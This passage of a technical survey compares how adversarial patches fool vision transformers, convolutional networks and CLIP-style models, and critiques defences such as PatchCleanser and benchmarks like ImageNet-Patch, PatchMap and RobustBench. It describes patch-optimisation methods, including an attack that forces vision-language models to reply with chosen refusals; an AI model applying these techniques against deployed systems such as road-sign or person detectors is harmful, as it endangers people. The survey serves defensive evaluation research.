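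Gu and colleagues moved finished patches and found that a shift of one pixel ruined them on both transformers and convolutional networks, leaving success rates of about 0.3% on DeiT-small and 0.06% on ResNet-50. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023), by contrast, describes the need for exact alignment as something that sets transformers apart from convolutional networks. The architectures did differ when the shift was a whole block. DeiT-tiny still failed on 29.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 0.5%, because the transformer received the same block intact in a new place. On DeiT-small the figure was only 8.4%, so even an aligned patch loses most of its effect when it moves.

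If Naseer and colleagues placed their patches at random, as Brown's method does, the patches almost never lined up with the grid, and this misalignment would have helped the transformers.

### Dense and sparse changes

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) varied what the attacker could do inside a block. The attack picks the block that receives the most attention in the fifth layer, then optimises that block's pixels to cause a wrong label and attract more attention. For convolutional networks, it picks the block with the largest gradients. The table shows accuracy in percent on 2,500 ImageNet images.

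| Permitted change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One block, any values | 6.3 | 24.0 |
| One block, at most 128/255 per value | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| One block, at most 32/255 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| One block, at most 8/255 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| 0.4% of the image's pixels, in one block | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| 0.4% of the image's pixels, anywhere | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.05% of the image's pixels, in one block | 69.0 | 57.0 |

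The transformer does worse when the attacker can change most of a block, and better when the changes are faint, few or scattered. Testing a defence on both networks with only one kind of patch may therefore make it seem suited to one architecture when the result is due to the kind of patch.

Some of the scattered-pixel accuracies are too high because the search missed stronger attacks. When the attacker could change 0.05% of the pixels, ResNet-50 kept 38.5% accuracy if those pixels had to lie within 32 blocks and 49.2% if they could be anywhere in the image. An attacker who can use the whole image can always choose pixels in the same 32 blocks, so the second figure is at least 10.7 points too high.

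Fu and colleagues' results for faint changes also conflict with those of Gu and colleagues, who limited changes to 8/255 and found DeiT-small easier to fool than ResNet-50. The fooling rates were 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet-50 when the patch covered one block, and 38.7% and 20.9% when it was 32 pixels wide. Fu and colleagues used the networks' published weights, so their ResNet-50 had not been trained in the same way as DeiT. They also attacked the most promising block in each image, while Gu and colleagues averaged over positions. Either difference could explain the conflict, but no experiment has tested them separately.

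### How much depends on training

Training alone can change a model's score substantially. ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture, but ViT-B was pretrained on a larger dataset, while DeiT-B was trained only on ImageNet, with heavily altered images. Under the plain gradient attack in Lovisotto and colleagues' table, DeiT-B kept 36.0% accuracy and ViT-B 13.5%. This 22.5-point gap is larger than the 19.1-point gap between DeiT-B and ResNet-50, which has a different architecture.

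Gu and colleagues found a similar effect within a convolutional network. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight standardisation, which rescales the network's weights during training, and one adversarial patch fooled it on 51.3% of images. When they added group normalisation, which rescales the network's features, the rate rose to 71.1%. Clean accuracy was 93.6% without group normalisation and 93.8% with it, so a user could not have seen the added vulnerability from ordinary test results.

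More pretraining data may help, but the evidence is mixed. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that transformers with enough pretraining data were generally at least as robust as ResNets, mostly against changes to the whole image. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches made on convolutional networks hid people from one transformer in 66.4% of images and from a version trained on the larger ImageNet-21k in 40.0%. ViT-B did poorly against patches made specifically for it, which suggests that this advantage may not hold against a stronger attack.

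### Vision-language models as classifiers

A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind used for classification, has one network $g$ that turns an image into a list of numbers and another, $h$, that does the same for text. To classify an image, the user writes a short description $t_c$ of each class, and the model picks the closest:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_c\; \cos\big(g(x),\, h(t_c)\big)$$

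This is zero-shot classification, because the model needs no training on the dataset. Most current versions use a vision transformer for $g$. A patch that misleads $g$ misleads every classifier built on it.

*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a universal patch for infrared pictures of people. In the examples it shows, CLIP's confidence in "person" was at least 96% before the attack. CLIP labelled the patched pictures "zebra", "elephant" or "frisbee", some with over 90% confidence. The patch also worked on EVA-CLIP, a larger model with different pretraining data. These are selected examples, so they show that the attack can succeed but not how often it does.

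*When Surfaces Lie* (2026) measures how a distortion that imitates wrinkles in a surface affects zero-shot accuracy. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far, tuned the wrinkles for each model. Accuracy fell by 54 points for OpenCLIP, 51 for OpenAI's CLIP, 40 for Meta-CLIP and 32 for EVA-CLIP. OpenAI's and Meta's models both use the ViT-L/14 architecture, so the 11-point difference between them must come from something else, such as their training data or their accuracy before the attack.

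Accuracy points lost can mislead when models start from different levels, since a model can't lose accuracy it never had. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two models that answer questions about pictures, changing the whole image. Llama 3.2 Vision lost less accuracy than LLaVA but started from a lower level, so the smaller loss doesn't by itself show that it was more robust. Reporting accuracy before and after the attack avoids this ambiguity.

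Models that reply in free text raise another scoring problem because, unlike ordinary classifiers, they can decline to name a class. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes an attacker who sees only the model's final answer and designs patches that make it reply with a chosen phrase, such as "I am sorry" or "I do not know". It reports similar results on classification for BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, all from 2023. A tester has to decide in advance whether a refusal counts as an error, and it usually should if the system must act on the answer.

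Models again rank differently under accidental damage than under deliberate attack. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that CLIP models with a transformer withstood common corruptions better than those with a ResNet. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' result for corrupted blocks, but it does not cover adversarial patches.

### PatchCleanser on road signs

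PatchCleanser certifies an image if the classifier still gives the right label under every pair of masks. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a ResNet without special training met this condition for about 40% of images. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues reported that normally trained networks meet it for only 1.7% to 4.8% of the road signs in GTSRB.

PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test, although its masks covered about the same share of the image as on ImageNet. The threat model allowed one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, and each of the 36 masks covered 8% or 9%. The difference in results comes from the images. A photograph of a dog contains many clues to its class, but a 30 km/h sign differs from an 80 km/h sign in a single digit. Saxena and colleagues found that a single mask at the border caused an error on about 3% of images, while each of the four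 masks over the centre caused one on 50% to 59%.

Their remedy was to train the network on images with the masks already in place. For each training image, they drew two masks from PatchCleanser's own set and looked for the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)}\; L\big(x\odot m_i\odot m_j,\; y;\,\theta\big)$$

Every training image carried masks. The mask $m_j$ was drawn at random from all 36. The mask $m_i$ was drawn half the time from the 16 masks nearest the centre and otherwise from all 36, so it was one of those 16 masks 72% of the time. PatchCleanser itself did not change, so its proof still applies.

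The experiments used two networks. One is a small network with five convolutional layers and 0.73 million weights, trained from scratch on images of 32 by 32 pixels. The other is a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to images of signs at 128 by 128 pixels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, PatchCleanser | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, PatchCleanser |
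|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, masked images | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

PatchCleanser made both networks slightly worse against real patches when they were trained normally, because they mislabelled so many masked images. When they were trained with masked images, the defence helped both, and clean accuracy under it fell by only 0.6 and 2.4 points.

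Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images because each image needs 666 predictions. The resulting sampling error on the certified figures is about two points, far too small to explain gains of 51.8 and 55.2 points. They trained each network only once per setting, so smaller differences are less certain. For example, masked training lowered the small network's undefended accuracy on patched signs by 6.1 points and raised ResNet-50's by 4.1, but repeated runs might not reproduce either change.

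The accuracy on patched signs was measured with a fixed attack, which ran for 100 steps against the undefended network at one random position per image. Even the undefended networks kept at least 70% accuracy under this attack, whereas Nan and colleagues' patches, which had twice the area and always sat in the centre, left another road-sign network with 13.7%. The robust accuracy of the normally trained ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser could therefore lie anywhere between the certified 4.8% and the 74.6% measured under the fixed attack. With masked training, the range is 60.0% to 85.7%. The low certified figure for normal training shows that the proof fails on road signs, but an adaptive attack would be needed to find out how often the defence itself fails.

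The baseline also makes the method seem newer than it is. Xiang and colleagues had already trained their PatchCleanser networks on images with random squares blanked out. The study of road signs uses "original" to mean PatchCleanser with a normally trained network, and doesn't test training with random squares. Its results show that road signs need some form of masked training, but not that using PatchCleanser's own masks or emphasising the centre works better than using random squares.

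No training can certify every sign. Suppose a 30 sign $x$ and an 80 sign $x'$ look the same except under two masks:

$$x\odot m_1\odot m_2 \;=\; x'\odot m_1\odot m_2$$

The network then gives both the same label, so PatchCleanser can certify at most one of them. On the 32-pixel images, two masks can hide up to 162 pixels, while an attacker's single patch covers only 25. So some signs that PatchCleanser can never certify may be safe from any patch of that size, and a defence with smaller masks could in principle certify them.

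Two real photographs always differ outside the masks, so a network could learn from the edge of a digit or the rim of the sign. It is not known whether such clues would still help with another country's signs or another camera.

### Other properties of a dataset

**Resolution.** Many defences have settings in pixels, so their effect depends on the resolution of the images. *Local Gradients Smoothing* works on blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, which cover 0.25% of the 299-pixel images in its first test but 22% of a CIFAR-10 image. PatchBlock's recommended window is 50 pixels wide, too large to fit into a CIFAR-10 image. The effect of a patch of fixed size also depends on resolution. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the corner reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 13.1% at a resolution of 224, but only to about 40% at 384, where it controls one of 576 blocks instead of one of 196. To cover the same share of the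 image at 384, the patch would have to be about 27 pixels wide.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser did better on large objects, but road signs in GTSRB are still hard to certify even though they fill most of the picture. The relevant size is that of the part that distinguishes one class from another, which a dataset's documentation rarely gives.

**Similarity between classes.** Look-alike signs also cause false alarms in AdvQDet, which compares queries. The two defences work in entirely different ways, and testing on ImageNet alone would not have revealed either problem.

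**Number of classes.** Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 2.3% on GTSRB and 0.1% on ImageNet, so 10% accuracy under attack means something different on each. For a model like CLIP, whose score for one class doesn't depend on which others are in the list, an image keeps its correct label as long as

$$s_y(x') - \max_{c\neq y} s_c(x') > 0$$

where $s_c$ is the similarity between the image and the description of class $c$. Adding a class can raise the maximum and never lowers it. On the same images, accuracy under the strongest attack can therefore only fall or stay the same as the list grows. An attacker who needs one particular wrong label faces a harder task. In Gu and colleagues' tests, one block fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images when any wrong label would do and on 24.9% when they had picked the label at random.

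The dataset can also change how much an architectural detail matters. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, studied transformers that compute two sets of attention weights and subtract one from the other, $A_1 - \lambda A_2$, to cancel out irrelevant content. If the gradients of the two sets point in opposite directions, the subtraction adds their sizes:

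$$\lVert\nabla (A_1-\lambda A_2)\rVert = \lVert\nabla A_1\rVert + \lambda\,\lVert\nabla A_2\rVert$$

With $\lambda=0.8$ and gradients of equal size, the result is 1.8 times as sensitive to a small change as $A_1$ alone if the gradients point in opposite directions, and 0.2 times as sensitive if they point the same way. Takahashi and colleagues argue that training favours opposite directions. In their experiments, faint changes and patches generally fooled these networks at least as often as they fooled ordinary transformers. The gap was widest on CIFAR and COCO, which have few classes, and narrower on ImageNet. The datasets also differ in other ways, so it is uncertain whether the number of classes explains this pattern.

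**Settings tuned on one dataset.** TeCoA and FARE make CLIP more robust through brief adversarial training on ImageNet. According to *Double Visual Defense* (2025), both do well on ImageNet, but on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, TeCoA lowers CLIP's accuracy by about 50 points and FARE by about 45. The paper's own model, adversarially trained on much more varied data, was almost seven times as accurate as the next best model on a dataset of cars. All these models were trained against faint changes to the whole image, but a patch defence with thresholds or prompts chosen on one dataset could also do worse on others.

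### Separating the effects of model, dataset and training

For a fair comparison of architectures, both networks need the same training data and method, as in Gu and colleagues' pairs, and similar clean accuracy. Scoring only the images that both networks label correctly removes the remaining difference in clean accuracy. The adversarial patch should cover the same share of each image and be tested in the centre and at the edge, both aligned and misaligned with the transformer's grid of input patches. The attacks can't be identical, because an attack that suits a convolutional network may not exploit the transformer's attention. The tester should use the strongest attack available for each network and add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.

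Testing a defence on several similar networks gives little indication of how it would do on different ones. *STRAP-ViT* reports results for two networks, both transformers, and two datasets, including 78.8% accuracy on ImageNet against Brown's patch and 77.2% against GDPA. The datasets, ImageNet and Caltech-101, both consist of photographs of everyday objects, so the results also give little indication of how the defence would do on road signs.

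To measure the effect of the dataset, a tester would keep the architecture, the training method, and the relative size of patch and masks the same. The tester would also choose the defence's settings on each dataset by the same rule. ImageNet differs from GTSRB in the number of classes and the size of the images, among other things, and a tester could separate these two effects by reducing ImageNet to 43 classes or shrinking its images to 32 pixels. With CLIP, a tester can change the list of classes without retraining.

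Measuring the effect of training is simpler, and Saxena and colleagues' experiment does it well. Within each row pair of their results, only the training differs. Writing $a$ for certified accuracy, the gain from masked training was larger for ResNet-50 than for the small network by

$$\big(a_{\text{ResNet, masked}} - a_{\text{ResNet, normal}}\big) - \big(a_{\text{small, masked}} - a_{\text{small, normal}}\big) = 55.2 - 51.8 = 3.4$$

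points. The two networks differ in size, resolution and pretraining, so these 3.4 points can't be credited to any one of them. With a single training run per setting, they may also be chance. Three or more runs for each of the four settings would show how much certified accuracy varies when nothing but the random starting point changes.

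## Shared test sets and leaderboards

When two papers test their defences on different images with different attacks, a difference in the scores may come from the defences or from the tests. A shared benchmark removes some of this doubt by fixing part of the test. Some benchmarks provide a published set of already distorted photographs for every network to classify. Others fix the attack procedure and run it afresh against each network.

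Ready-made test sets and benchmarks that run a new attack on each network both give an upper bound on robust accuracy. When a ready-made set holds several distorted versions of each image, testers usually report the average accuracy over all versions. Counting an image as correct only if the network classifies every version correctly gives a tighter bound and needs no extra computation. A new attack usually gives an even tighter bound, because it searches for weaknesses in the network being tested. Neither kind of benchmark gives a lower bound, which requires a proof.

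### Ten patches for every network

Making adversarial patches is slow and easily goes wrong if the settings are poor, so *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides testers with ten ready-made ones. Each covers 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of an ImageNet image, and has its own target label, such as "banana", "electric guitar" or "soap dispenser".

A ready-made patch has to work on networks its makers have never seen. Pintor and colleagues therefore optimised each patch on three networks together (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet):

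$$\min_p\; \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\left[\sum_{m=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{20} L_m\big(A(p,x_j,l,t),\,\hat y\big)\right]$$

Pintor and colleagues used the method of Brown and colleagues, but limited $t$ to rotations and added up the losses $L_m$ of the three networks. They optimised each patch for 5,000 rounds on 20 images, rotating it by up to 22.5 degrees and moving it up to 68 pixels from the centre in each direction. They then pasted every patch into the same 5,000 validation images at random angles and positions, which gave 50,000 test images.

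They scored 127 networks and gave detailed figures for 15. The table shows some of these figures as percentages. The last column counts only images that received the patch's target label.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | normal, used to make the patches | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 |
| ResNet-18 | normal, used to make the patches | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 |
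| GoogLeNet | normal | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 |
| MobileNet | normal | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 |
| Inception v3 | normal | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | adversarial, faint changes | 64.1 | 48.6 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50 (Wong) | adversarial, faint changes | 53.5 | 38.5 | 0.3 |
| Best of three networks with more data | far more training images | 83.8 | 77.4 | 0.8 |

On networks that were not used to create them, the patches rarely produce their target label but still cause many errors. The target label often ranks near the top. On GoogLeNet, it was among the five highest-scoring labels for 32.6% of the images.

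The three adversarially trained networks lost 13 to 16 points of accuracy, and the three normally trained ones outside the original trio lost 20 to 28. Training against faint changes therefore seems to give some protection against patches, though Pintor and colleagues stress that it is much weaker than the protection against the faint changes themselves. Training on altered but not adversarial images gave mixed results, and one such network's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 19.1%.

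A patch also lowers accuracy simply by covering part of the image. To measure this effect, Pintor and colleagues pasted in patches with random content. Networks' accuracy on these images rose almost perfectly linearly with their accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy was a less reliable predictor for the optimised patches, so the test set measures something that clean accuracy does not.

However, the bound can be extremely loose. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) tested the same ten patches on a vision transformer, ViT-B, whose accuracy was 82.7%, only 2.4 points lower than on clean images. When Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a 16-pixel-wide patch in the centre of each image against a ViT-B with about the same clean accuracy, accuracy fell to 0.2%. An attacker allowed a 50-pixel-wide patch could reproduce this smaller one, which has a tenth of the area, and leave the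 remaining pixels unchanged. The transformer's high accuracy on the ready-made patches shows that patches made on three convolutional networks transfer poorly to it. Pintor and colleagues themselves describe the set as a quick first check, to be followed by attacks on the network being tested.

### The same patches in every position

ImageNet-Patch puts each patch in one random place per image. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved the same ten patches across the image two pixels at a time and recorded the label and confidence that a normally trained ResNet-50 gave at each position. They did this with the patches at full size and shrunk to 25 and 10 pixels, and called the results PatchMap.

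The table combines their results for two of the patches on ResNet-50. It shows the percentage of images ResNet-50 classified correctly without the patch that it misclassified with the patch.

| Position | "Plate", 50 pixels | "Guitar", 50 pixels | "Plate", 25 pixels | "Guitar", 25 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39 | 32 | 19 | 19 |
| Best of four preset positions | 32 | 27 | 15 | 16 |
| On the object, found by segmentation | 46 | 36 | 21 | 22 |
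| Worst position for each image | 84 | 94 | 79 | 82 |

ResNet-50 keeps 68% of its correct labels when the guitar patch is placed at random, but only 6% when the attacker chooses the best position for the same patch in each image. The plate patch does more harm than the guitar patch at random positions, but less when each is in its best position. Results from a benchmark that fixes or randomises the position can therefore be misleading about both a network's robustness and which patch is more dangerous.

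On about 70% of images, even the 10-pixel patches caused an error in at least one position. These patches cover 0.2% of the picture, not the 2% that Kimhi and colleagues state. Some of the errors may occur because the network barely classified the image correctly without a patch, or because the patch covers one decisive detail. Testing plain grey squares in the same positions would show how many errors have these causes.

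The segmentation row shows results for a shortcut for attackers who cannot query the network. They use a separate network to outline the object, then put the patch where it covers as much of the object as possible. With the full-size plate patch on five networks, this raised the error rate by about 6 percentage points compared with a random position. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the error rate was 39% instead of 36%. The shortcut still causes far fewer errors than the worst position, so a tester who uses it overestimates robustness by a wide margin.

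PatchMap is probably much smaller than its description suggests. Testing all 50,000 validation images with ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions would take about 19 billion predictions, but Kimhi and colleagues report between 100 and 150 million for the first release. Leaving out positions where the patch would extend beyond the frame explains only a small part of the difference. The reported number would cover a few hundred images with every patch and size. That is enough to show that position matters, given the large gap between 32% and 94%, but it provides little basis for comparing individual classes. The maps also describe a single network, and a larger release with other architectures was still to come.

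### Patches combined with noise

Photographs taken in poor light are noisy, so Kumar and Agarwal studied images that have both noise and a patch. They pasted the ten patches into 2,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They added three kinds of noise to the test portion: Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value a little; shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light; and impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. The resulting dataset contains 40,000 patched images without noise and 48,000 with it.

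A separate test compared ten classifiers on 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the percentage accuracy of five of them at a mild noise level.

| Network | Clean | Patch | Patch and Gaussian noise | Patch and impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.1 | 29.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 46.5 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 60.9 | 19.7 | 12.5 |
| ViT-B | 85.1 | 82.7 | 68.2 | 62.8 |
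| Swin-Tiny | 85.7 | 83.7 | 67.0 | 66.1 |

The table has no column for noise alone, so it doesn't show how much of the drop the noise would have caused without a patch. If the two acted independently, accuracy with both would be about

$$a_{\text{both}} \approx \frac{a_{\text{patch}}\; a_{\text{noise}}}{a_{\text{clean}}}$$

For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, this would require an accuracy of about 27% with noise alone.

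The success rates are better evidence that noise strengthens the patch, because noise alone would hardly ever make a network choose the patch's target label, such as "electric guitar". On ResNet-50, the patches produced their target label on 7.0% of images without noise and on 30.3% with impulse noise. On ViT-B, the rate rose from 0.7% to 5.7%. A defence that passes a test on patched photographs without noise may therefore face a more effective patch in photographs taken in the dark, but nobody has tested a patch defence on these noisy images.

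Kumar and Agarwal used their collection mainly to train detectors that decide whether an image contains a patch. Each detector feeds features from VGG-16 or ViT into a simple classifier. The detectors did worse on patches they had not trained on, which bears on whether a defence can be fitted to a shared set. With VGG-16 features, the best detector was right on 99.0% of ImageNet images when it had trained on the same patch. When detectors were trained on one patch and tested on the other nine, the best combination, with ViT features, averaged 76.9%, compared with about 96.5% on familiar patches. Adding noise to the test images lowered accuracy by about another 5 or 6 points. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the high scores on familiar patches can give a "false sense of security".

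An earlier collection with the same ten patches gave similar results. In *Robustness Benchmarking of Image Classifiers for Physical Adversarial Attack Detection*, Ojaswee and Agarwal trained whole networks as detectors on one patch at a time and tested them on all ten. The detector based on Xception averaged 78.2% on ImageNet and 71.6% on COCO images, which it had not been trained on. The VGG-16 detector's average fell by only 1.5 points from ImageNet to COCO.

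Even the "unseen" patches in these tests are very similar to the ones used in training. One group made all ten patches with the same method, on the same three networks and at the same size. A patch that blends into the picture, like Dutta and Zhang's, would be a harder test.

### Corruptions, random and targeted

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet's validation images, is the standard test set for accidental damage. As Pintor and colleagues describe it, the set contains 75 computer-generated corruptions (15 types at five severity levels each) from four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. A network's score is its average accuracy over types and levels, so it measures performance under typical damage rather than the worst case an attacker would choose. All the corruptions affect the whole picture, so the set does not test local distortions.

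Sarkar and colleagues built a counterpart test set with RLAB, their attack that distorts the squares of an image where a network is most sensitive. For ImageNet, they attacked ResNet-50 using squares of 8 by 8 pixels. The first severity level is the distorted image when ResNet-50 first misclassifies it. For levels two to five, they multiplied that distortion by the level number.

At the highest distortion level, the average L2 distance from the original image was 58.8 for RLAB's noise and 99.3 for ImageNet-C's. For blur, the distances were 25.6 and 79.8. Most networks did worse on RLAB's images, even though its changes were smaller. The table gives accuracy in percent over all five levels. For each type of distortion, all three columns cover the same photographs.

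| Network | No noise | ImageNet-C noise | RLAB noise | No blur | ImageNet-C blur | RLAB blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal training | 100 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 100 | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 94.2 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 88.7 | 51.6 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50, NoisyMix | 92.5 | 64.8 | 36.0 | 87.5 | 48.3 | 43.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50, adversarial training | 79.6 | 31.2 | 25.9 | 68.7 | 23.5 | 38.0 |
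| DeiT-B | 93.4 | 89.0 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| AlexNet | 67.6 | 12.5 | 19.3 | 51.5 | 12.8 | 22.3 |

AugMix and NoisyMix are training methods that mix altered copies of images. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that RLAB's images lower the accuracy of all the robust models more than ImageNet-C's do. But in their full tables, one of the twelve networks did better on RLAB's noise than on ImageNet-C's, and three did better on RLAB's blur. The blur comparison is inexact because ImageNet-C has no Gaussian blur, and they used its defocus blur instead.

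The first row is 0% because the set contains only images that ResNet-50 labelled correctly before RLAB distorted them and incorrectly afterwards. This puts networks that resemble ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, and many of the robust models in the comparison are ResNet-50s with different training. DeiT-B, a transformer, and AlexNet, a much older design, did comparatively well. The low scores could therefore be due to the careful placement of the distortion, the selection of images that suit ResNet-50's weaknesses, or both. Putting the same noise into the same number of random squares would separate the two effects.

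The distortion is more local at some levels than at others. If L2 grows in proportion to the level, the first level has an L2 of about 12. Noise of the strength RLAB uses elsewhere would then cover a little under a fifth of the image. The set therefore tests something between a patch and a corruption of the whole image.

### Running the attacks afresh

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the usual choice for benchmarks that attack each network separately. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes AutoAttack's four parts, which run in a fixed order.

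1. Projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself.
2. The same method with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces each of several wrong labels.
4. Square Attack, the only part that works without gradients.

The second part covers a blind spot of the first. If a network multiplies all its class scores by 100, its labels stay the same, but the probability of the true class can round to exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy to 0. The alternative loss divides the lead of the true class by another difference between scores:

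$$-\,\frac{f_y - \max_{c\neq y} f_c}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The factor of 100 cancels out.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier attacks. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. This is stricter than averaging results over attacks, which Croce and colleagues identify as a flaw in an earlier benchmark called DEEPSEC. AutoAttack also needs no tuning, which removes a common cause of weak tests.

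RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, and its maintainers run the evaluation themselves. Attacks that make faint changes to the whole image may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A separate ranking uses corruption sets such as ImageNet-C. Each entry must have a public paper, meet three technical conditions and, unless its listing is provisional, include the network's weights.

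- **Useful gradients.** This rules out steps such as rounding, which mask gradients. BPDA can get round them, but someone has to choose the substitute for each defence, which is hard to standardise.
- **No randomness.** A random defence can label the same image differently from run to run, so robust accuracy itself needs another definition. EOT is also not always a strong enough attack.
- **No optimisation when classifying.** A defence that solves an optimisation problem for every image makes backpropagation very costly or impractical, and testers usually need a loss written specially for it.

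Croce and colleagues accept that these rules exclude some defences that may work. They prefer a reliable ranking of fewer defences to a ranking that greatly overestimates some, and they promise to relax the rules when reliable standard tests appear. RobustBench does not restrict provably robust models.

Most defences built for patches would fail at least one condition. DIFFender adds random noise, NAPPure optimises for every image, and Hayes's defence blacks out regions using a threshold that has no useful gradient. Adversarial training on patches would qualify. The rules thus favour defences that change the network's weights over those that clean the image first, so a ranking under them can't show which approach is better.

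A fixed set of attacks can fail even on networks that meet the conditions. Croce and colleagues describe a network whose developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%. Square Attack had reduced accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, which is a known symptom of gradient masking. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever this drop exceeds 0.2 points. RobustBench also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found alongside AutoAttack's figure.

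In the CIFAR-10 ranking that Croce and colleagues published in 2021, the best network correctly classified 66.6% of images under attack and 92.2% of clean images, and the leading entries all used variants of adversarial training. The ranking's website has since added newer networks, so these are not the current top scores.

None of the main leaderboards covers local distortions. RobustBench started with common corruptions and faint changes limited by two distance measures. Croce and colleagues listed patches and changes to a few pixels as possible later additions. Pintor and colleagues used RobustBench's 5,000 ImageNet images so that their patches would be easy to add to it. MultiRobustBench, which also has a public leaderboard, doesn't cover patches either. The closest thing to a common test of patch defences is a comparison of eleven of them on object detectors, which label individual objects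 rather than the whole image.

### What a ready-made set is good for

Testing on ready-made adversarial images takes far less computation than generating new ones. Testing a network on ImageNet-Patch takes 50,000 classifications. Running Karmon's method for its full 10,000 rounds on 5,000 images would take 50 million, each followed by a backward pass. A small laboratory can run the ImageNet-Patch test on every defence it knows of.

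They also make comparisons more precise. Suppose two defences classify the same 5,000 attacked images, one with 60% accuracy and the other with 58%. If $b$ images fool only the second defence and $c$ images fool only the first, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

With $b=200$ and $c=100$, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points, so a gap of 2 points is very unlikely to be chance. If each group had drawn its own 5,000 images, the standard error would be about 1.0 point and the same gap would be doubtful. The result applies only to the patches in the set and doesn't show which defence would do better against an attacker who knows how it works.

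The objection that developers can fit a defence to a public test set is well supported. Kumar and Agarwal's detector with ViT features was trained directly on one of the ten ImageNet-Patch patches, and it scored about 20 points lower on new patches than on familiar ones. A developer who adjusts thresholds until the score on a public set improves is also fitting the defence to that set, only more slowly. Reuse increases the risk, because PatchMap and the two detector collections all take their patches from ImageNet-Patch, so a defence tuned to those ten would score well on four test sets. Keeping part of a set secret would reduce this problem. AutoAttack is also public, and a developer can fit a defence to its four parts, though that is harder because the attack adapts to each network.

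Keeping a test set secret would not tailor its images to the defence being tested. Chiang and colleagues broke *Local Gradients Smoothing* only when they built it into their attack. A fixed set of images could have revealed that weakness only if its makers had known the defence in advance. AutoAttack does better only if it runs through the whole defence with usable gradients, which RobustBench's entry rules are meant to ensure. Even then, someone has to choose the attacks. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks attacks by how close they come to the best result any of them finds.

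A poor score on a ready-made set is much more informative than a good one, because a stronger attack would not raise it. A developer can use such a set to discard weak defences early and reserve the more demanding adaptive attacks for the rest. Pintor and colleagues suggest that testers can also use their ten patches as starting points for attacks, refining them against a particular target.

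## Physical trials and tests of deployed systems

In a digital test, the network receives exactly the pixel values the attacker chose. When a patch is printed, the printer, the lighting and the camera all change those values. Karmon and colleagues' patches for single images would not work when printed, because they contain colours no printer can produce and fail when moved by one pixel. Digital tests can therefore overstate the danger, but they can also understate it, since an attacker outdoors may cover a whole sign or a person's clothes.

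Most physical trials concern object detectors for road signs or people, so their results carry over to image classifiers only in part.

### From the printer to the camera

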